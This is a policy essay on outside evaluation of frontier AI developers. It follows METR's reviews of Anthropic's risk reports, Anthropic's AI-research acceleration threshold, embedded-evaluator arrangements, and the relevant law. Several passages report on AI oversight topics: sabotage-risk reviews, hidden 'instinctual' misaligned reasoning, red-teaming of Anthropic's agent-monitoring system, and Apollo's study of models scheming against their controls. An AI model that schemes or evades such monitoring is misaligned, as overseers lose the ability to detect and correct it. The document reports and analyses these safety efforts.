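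Barnes's group gave up on a common standard because the companies differed too much in what they could easily do. Google already had teams and isolated machines for protecting Gmail data, so it could meet some security requirements with little extra work, while OpenAI would have much more to build. Smaller developers might find it easier to study a model's abilities in depth than to run a large monitoring operation. A single rule for everyone would have needed many exceptions or been far stricter than most cases required. The group settled for letting each company choose its own red lines, and hoped that outside pressure would make them stricter over time.

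She judged such a policy by whether it made clear when the company would stop. She liked Anthropic's first policy because it contained fairly hard commitments to stop. From OpenAI's section on security, she had the impression that the company was promising good security, not promising to stop if its security fell short. She had not read Google DeepMind's policy closely, but she thought the other companies' policies were generally less clear than Anthropic's about when they would stop.

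Commitments that depend on pressure can also be weakened. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, the part of its policy that Barnes had praised. One reasonable argument for doing so is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to less careful rivals. But that was just as true in 2023, and a commitment that lapses when competitors continue gives little protection in the situation it was meant for. The decision came up again that November, when the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026).

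### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's policy still had thresholds, and one of them faced a difficult test in 2026. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version of that threshold that took effect in July. Anthropic would meet it if the company observed or expected progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause was plausibly AI automating that research rather than, say, faster growth in computing power.

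Anthropic's evidence on automated research had already drawn criticism. In February it had argued, partly based on a staff survey, that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) found that the survey showed little about overall risk, because it was small and its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it. METR still accepted the conclusion, because other evidence, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model wasn't capable enough.

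Anthropic's next risk report, in August, rated the danger from automated research as low. A blog post about it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company was less confident in this rating than before and that models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's products and systems. The company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe the speed had doubled.

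In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&amp;D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then. These judgements are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

On the same day, METR published its estimate of the speed-up. Anthropic had given it internal data for the investigation and then redacted much of the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The best estimate is right at Anthropic's threshold, and the range extends well to both sides,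 so the measurement alone wasn't enough to determine whether the company had crossed it.

It also matters which speed-up the threshold measures. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that investigation, estimated how much AI must be speeding up researchers' work if the overall pace of progress has doubled. Some progress comes from growth in computing power, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. In a simple model where those improvements depend equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raised the figure to about ten, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. A company could therefore report a twofold or a tenfold speed-up from the same events, and a threshold of "two" on overall progress is much less cautious than it sounds.

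Early that November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

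In 2024 Barnes told Filan that she worried less about a brilliant model hiding everything than about a case where "there are a bunch of signs but it's just a bit fuzzy and confusing". She was thinking of suspicious behaviour that could pass for an ordinary training fault, but a similar problem arose at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together.

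The confusion did not prevent a decision, mainly because the threshold covered what Anthropic expected as well as what it had observed. If the policy had required proof of a doubling, the company could have kept arguing about the range from 1.3 to 3. But Barnes also wanted a policy to make clear when a company would stop. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had given up its unilateral commitments to pause, so it could announce that it had met the threshold and continue training.

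## Who checks the companies' tests

Nobody outside Anthropic could make the company stop training, and METR had never claimed to have that power. In 2024 Barnes was worried that people thought otherwise. Filan brought up a recent post on the forum LessWrong, in which Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that METR did not carry out third-party evaluations of AI companies and had not really claimed to, so it was unclear why people believed it did. Barnes was puzzled too. METR had told *Time* magazine that its work with companies was research collaboration, not auditing. METR had also said repeatedly, in OpenAI's published account of GPT-4, that it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

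Companies didn't have to let METR evaluate their models. When METR worked with a company on an evaluation, it signed a confidentiality agreement and needed permission to publish what it learned. It also couldn't order a company to delay a release. If METR raised no concerns about a model, that was no reason to feel reassured, because METR might never have seen the model or might not have been free to speak.

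The companies usually made contact first, asking METR to run an evaluation. METR was still working out what an evaluation should be, and would do some of it as practice.

### Designing, running and checking

Barnes compared testing AI models to testing car safety, where some people work out how to measure what happens in a crash, others crash the cars, and others check that everyone followed the procedures. METR mainly wanted to work on measurement. At a minimum, she wanted somebody outside the companies who could judge whether a company's test showed that its model was safe. The company or a government could run the test, or a commercial firm could run it while the government made sure the firm didn't get sloppy.

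By 2026 METR had designed the time-horizon measure, was testing models such as Mythos 5, and was reviewing the companies' own risk reports. This overlap is understandable in a small field, but it means that METR's verdict on a company's evidence can depend on METR's own tests. For example, METR accepted Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research partly because of its own evaluations, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the company's evidence. If METR's evaluations were wrong, its review would repeat the error.

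### What METR depends on

METR takes no payment for its evaluations or risk assessments. It relies on donations, and according to its updates page, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It does accept free access to models and free tokens, the units in which companies charge for using them. If a company withdrew the free tokens, donors could cover the cost, but they couldn't replace access to an unreleased model.

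METR's list of evaluation reports has 15 entries from March 2023 to September 2026, and METR worked in partnership with the developer on 12 of them. The other three cover models that anyone could download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR has mostly evaluated the leading American models with the companies' cooperation, and a company that disliked its conclusions could stop cooperating.

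When Barnes left OpenAI, she signed an agreement not to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed. She told Filan that she had understood it to allow true and reasonable criticism, that confidentiality already covered most of what she might have said, and that she had sold all her OpenAI shares in 2023.

Barnes wanted METR to be less like an animal-welfare campaigner and more like the person who measures the air quality in the chicken barn. That describes the job well, but METR still needs the companies to give it access.

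Filan asked Barnes how far outsiders should trust organisations like METR to be independent. She replied that METR had "very little ability" to provide oversight, and that nobody should think it was doing so until evaluators had access by right, the access was good enough for a meaningful evaluation, and they were free to disclose something about the results. She knew of no organisation that met these conditions. She allowed that the right of access might come from a voluntary commitment or an industry standard as well as from a law, so the practical question about a voluntary arrangement is how easily the company can back out.

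### Reviewing the companies' own reports

The first serious attempt after the interview came in October 2025, when METR reviewed a report by Anthropic. The report argued that the company's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read the unredacted report and a critical internal review of it, looked at samples of raw data from alignment tests, and interviewed key employees. They also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it.

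METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal, though METR thought this unlikely. A draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had revised its report to fix some of the problems.

This was much better for disclosure than asking permission afterwards. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions and told the public that the cuts were small and, on balance, justified. It could not publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist of assumptions that it expected its verdict to depend on. Anthropic had volunteered for the whole arrangement, and the access it gave METR was good for checking an argument but weaker for checking facts, since many of the facts came from Anthropic's own staff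 and documents.

Later reviews followed the same pattern. METR (2026) again worked from an unredacted report for a review published in March. In its May review of the evidence on automated research, METR posted its original criticism beside a version updated for Anthropic's planned corrections, and told readers to use the original. Publishing the original criticism makes it hard for a company to use a reviewer to polish its report in private.

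Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published a further review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October 2026. They disclose that they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and that the company could have redacted any part of their review or vetoed it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

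The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a harsh review that it could have suppressed, but when a favourable review appears under such terms, readers can't know whether an unfavourable one would have been published.

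### Going inside

Reviewing a company's report limits the reviewer to questions the company has thought to answer. In February and March 2026, METR tried a broader approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it got access to their most capable internal models and to specific non-public information, such as how the companies used those models internally. METR published the results in what it called its first Frontier Risk Report. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* adds that METR researcher David Rein worked inside Anthropic, looking for weaknesses that a model could exploit. He spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its AI agents.

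METR had far better access this time than it had to GPT-4 in 2023, when OpenAI would not let it fine-tune the model. But the exercise was a pilot, and any of the four companies could decline to repeat it.

In October, Anthropic went further and announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees had moved into the company's offices, with company equipment, and that Anthropic could still require some sensitive findings to be redacted. The company argued that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so outsiders should see the evidence and report reasoned conclusions. It also said that evaluators should not own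 shares in the company or depend on it financially.

Anthropic was working with two other evaluators, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In 2024, Barnes had imagined commercial evaluators, but with a government overseeing them.

### The November assessment

The fullest test of inside access so far is METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work, which ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed the company's internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no money but used free tokens, mostly to analyse the data.

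Its central finding, that progress had roughly doubled in speed, applied only to well-specified tasks. The main measurement behind this finding used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for choices made in the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave numbers from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. Its possible explanations were that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other causes had probably contributed to the speed-up in late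 2025.

Readers can argue about those figures because METR published them, but most of the other evidence isn't public. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the information could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redacted material was hard to describe without revealing it.

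Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. If the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, publishing a guide to speeding it up would add to the danger. But in an assessment of this kind, much of the evidence about the danger is also a trade secret, so the same reason could justify redacting almost anything useful. Better access makes this problem worse, because METR sees more that Anthropic would want to redact. A year earlier, METR had seen less and Anthropic had redacted little.

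The access was still useful because it let METR make a correction that nobody could have made from the public report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with the private version of the same report. Anthropic had said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but its central estimate in the private version was a speed-up of just below two. It thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

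Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that outside findings like these matter because most of what the public knows about the technology and its risks comes from the companies themselves.

### Is it too early to audit?

One reason to put evaluators inside a company is that some questions can only be answered there. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes such questions. Apollo, which studies whether AI models scheme against the people who control them, wants to know whether training rewards a model for subverting its own alignment or the controls on it, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when a company uses the model internally, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning would notice. An evaluator who gets a finished model shortly before release can study whether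 tests bring out the behaviour, and perhaps whether a reader would notice it. To answer the other two questions, the evaluator needs to see the training and the internal use.

But access alone won't be enough. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

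In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. An auditor needs clear claims and an agreed way to test them, but companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and the science is at an early stage. She would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Rival companies could then copy what works, scientists with no stake in the industry could join the debate, and everyone could judge how good the evaluators are. Cotra wrote in a personal capacity, but she works at METR, which carries out the kind of investigation she recommends, and she co-led its four-company report.

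Barnes is right that nobody can yet certify a model as safe the way an accountant certifies a company's books. But some useful checks don't need a settled science. METR made two ordinary audit findings when it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and that Anthropic's public statement about the speed-up sounded firmer than its private one.

Cotra's standard for evidence is harder to meet. She thinks readers should need to trust only the evaluators' honesty, not their judgement. She thought METR's August report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face came close, and that a careful reader's interpretation would be about as good as hers. The November assessment fell well short, because its readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points where METR itself said the evidence was most ambiguous.

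### OpenAI's narrower terms

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to embed evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements, which nobody had forced OpenAI to sign, and thought the four assessors were good choices. But he judged that the terms did not meet Altman's promise. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a different and weaker commitment, the White House accord, and did not mention the promise. He hoped the pilot would lead to the fuller version that Altman had promised.

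Apollo's own description supports him on access. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access", which are narrower than the access an employee on the risk team would have. Apollo got better terms on disclosure than METR did in 2023, when METR had to work with OpenAI under confidentiality and seek permission to publish. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so if Apollo can't see something important, it can at least warn readers about the gap.

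Neither company's arrangement gives evaluators a right to access. Anthropic and OpenAI chose the evaluators and set the terms. Ending the arrangements would hurt their reputations, probably more now that both have made public promises. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause suggests that this may not always be enough to deter them.

### What the law requires

In 2024, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to imposing a legal duty in the United States. Barnes thought it required companies to tell the government the results of the evaluations they ran, but doubted that it could make them run any. A company could comply by doing something half-hearted and reporting it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

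California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of the gap. A large developer must publish a framework that covers, among other things, its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, though it doesn't have to involve any. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This bears on Barnes's remark to Filan that she didn't know what the legal position would be if a company reported something very misleading. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar and doesn't require an outside evaluation either.

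At the federal level, companies pledged in the 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes the pledge, it commits a company only to having a partner, so a company could keep it with an arrangement much narrower than employee-like access. OpenAI's agreements may be an example of such an arrangement.

The European Union asks for more in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta declined. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms. A company can skip the outside test if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to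 be acceptable, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal while so few organisations can do the testing.

The AI Act backs the code with a legal power of access. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses. This is closer to Barnes's idea of access by right than anything the companies have offered. But the Act also binds those experts to confidentiality, so they could examine a model and still be unable to tell the public what they found.
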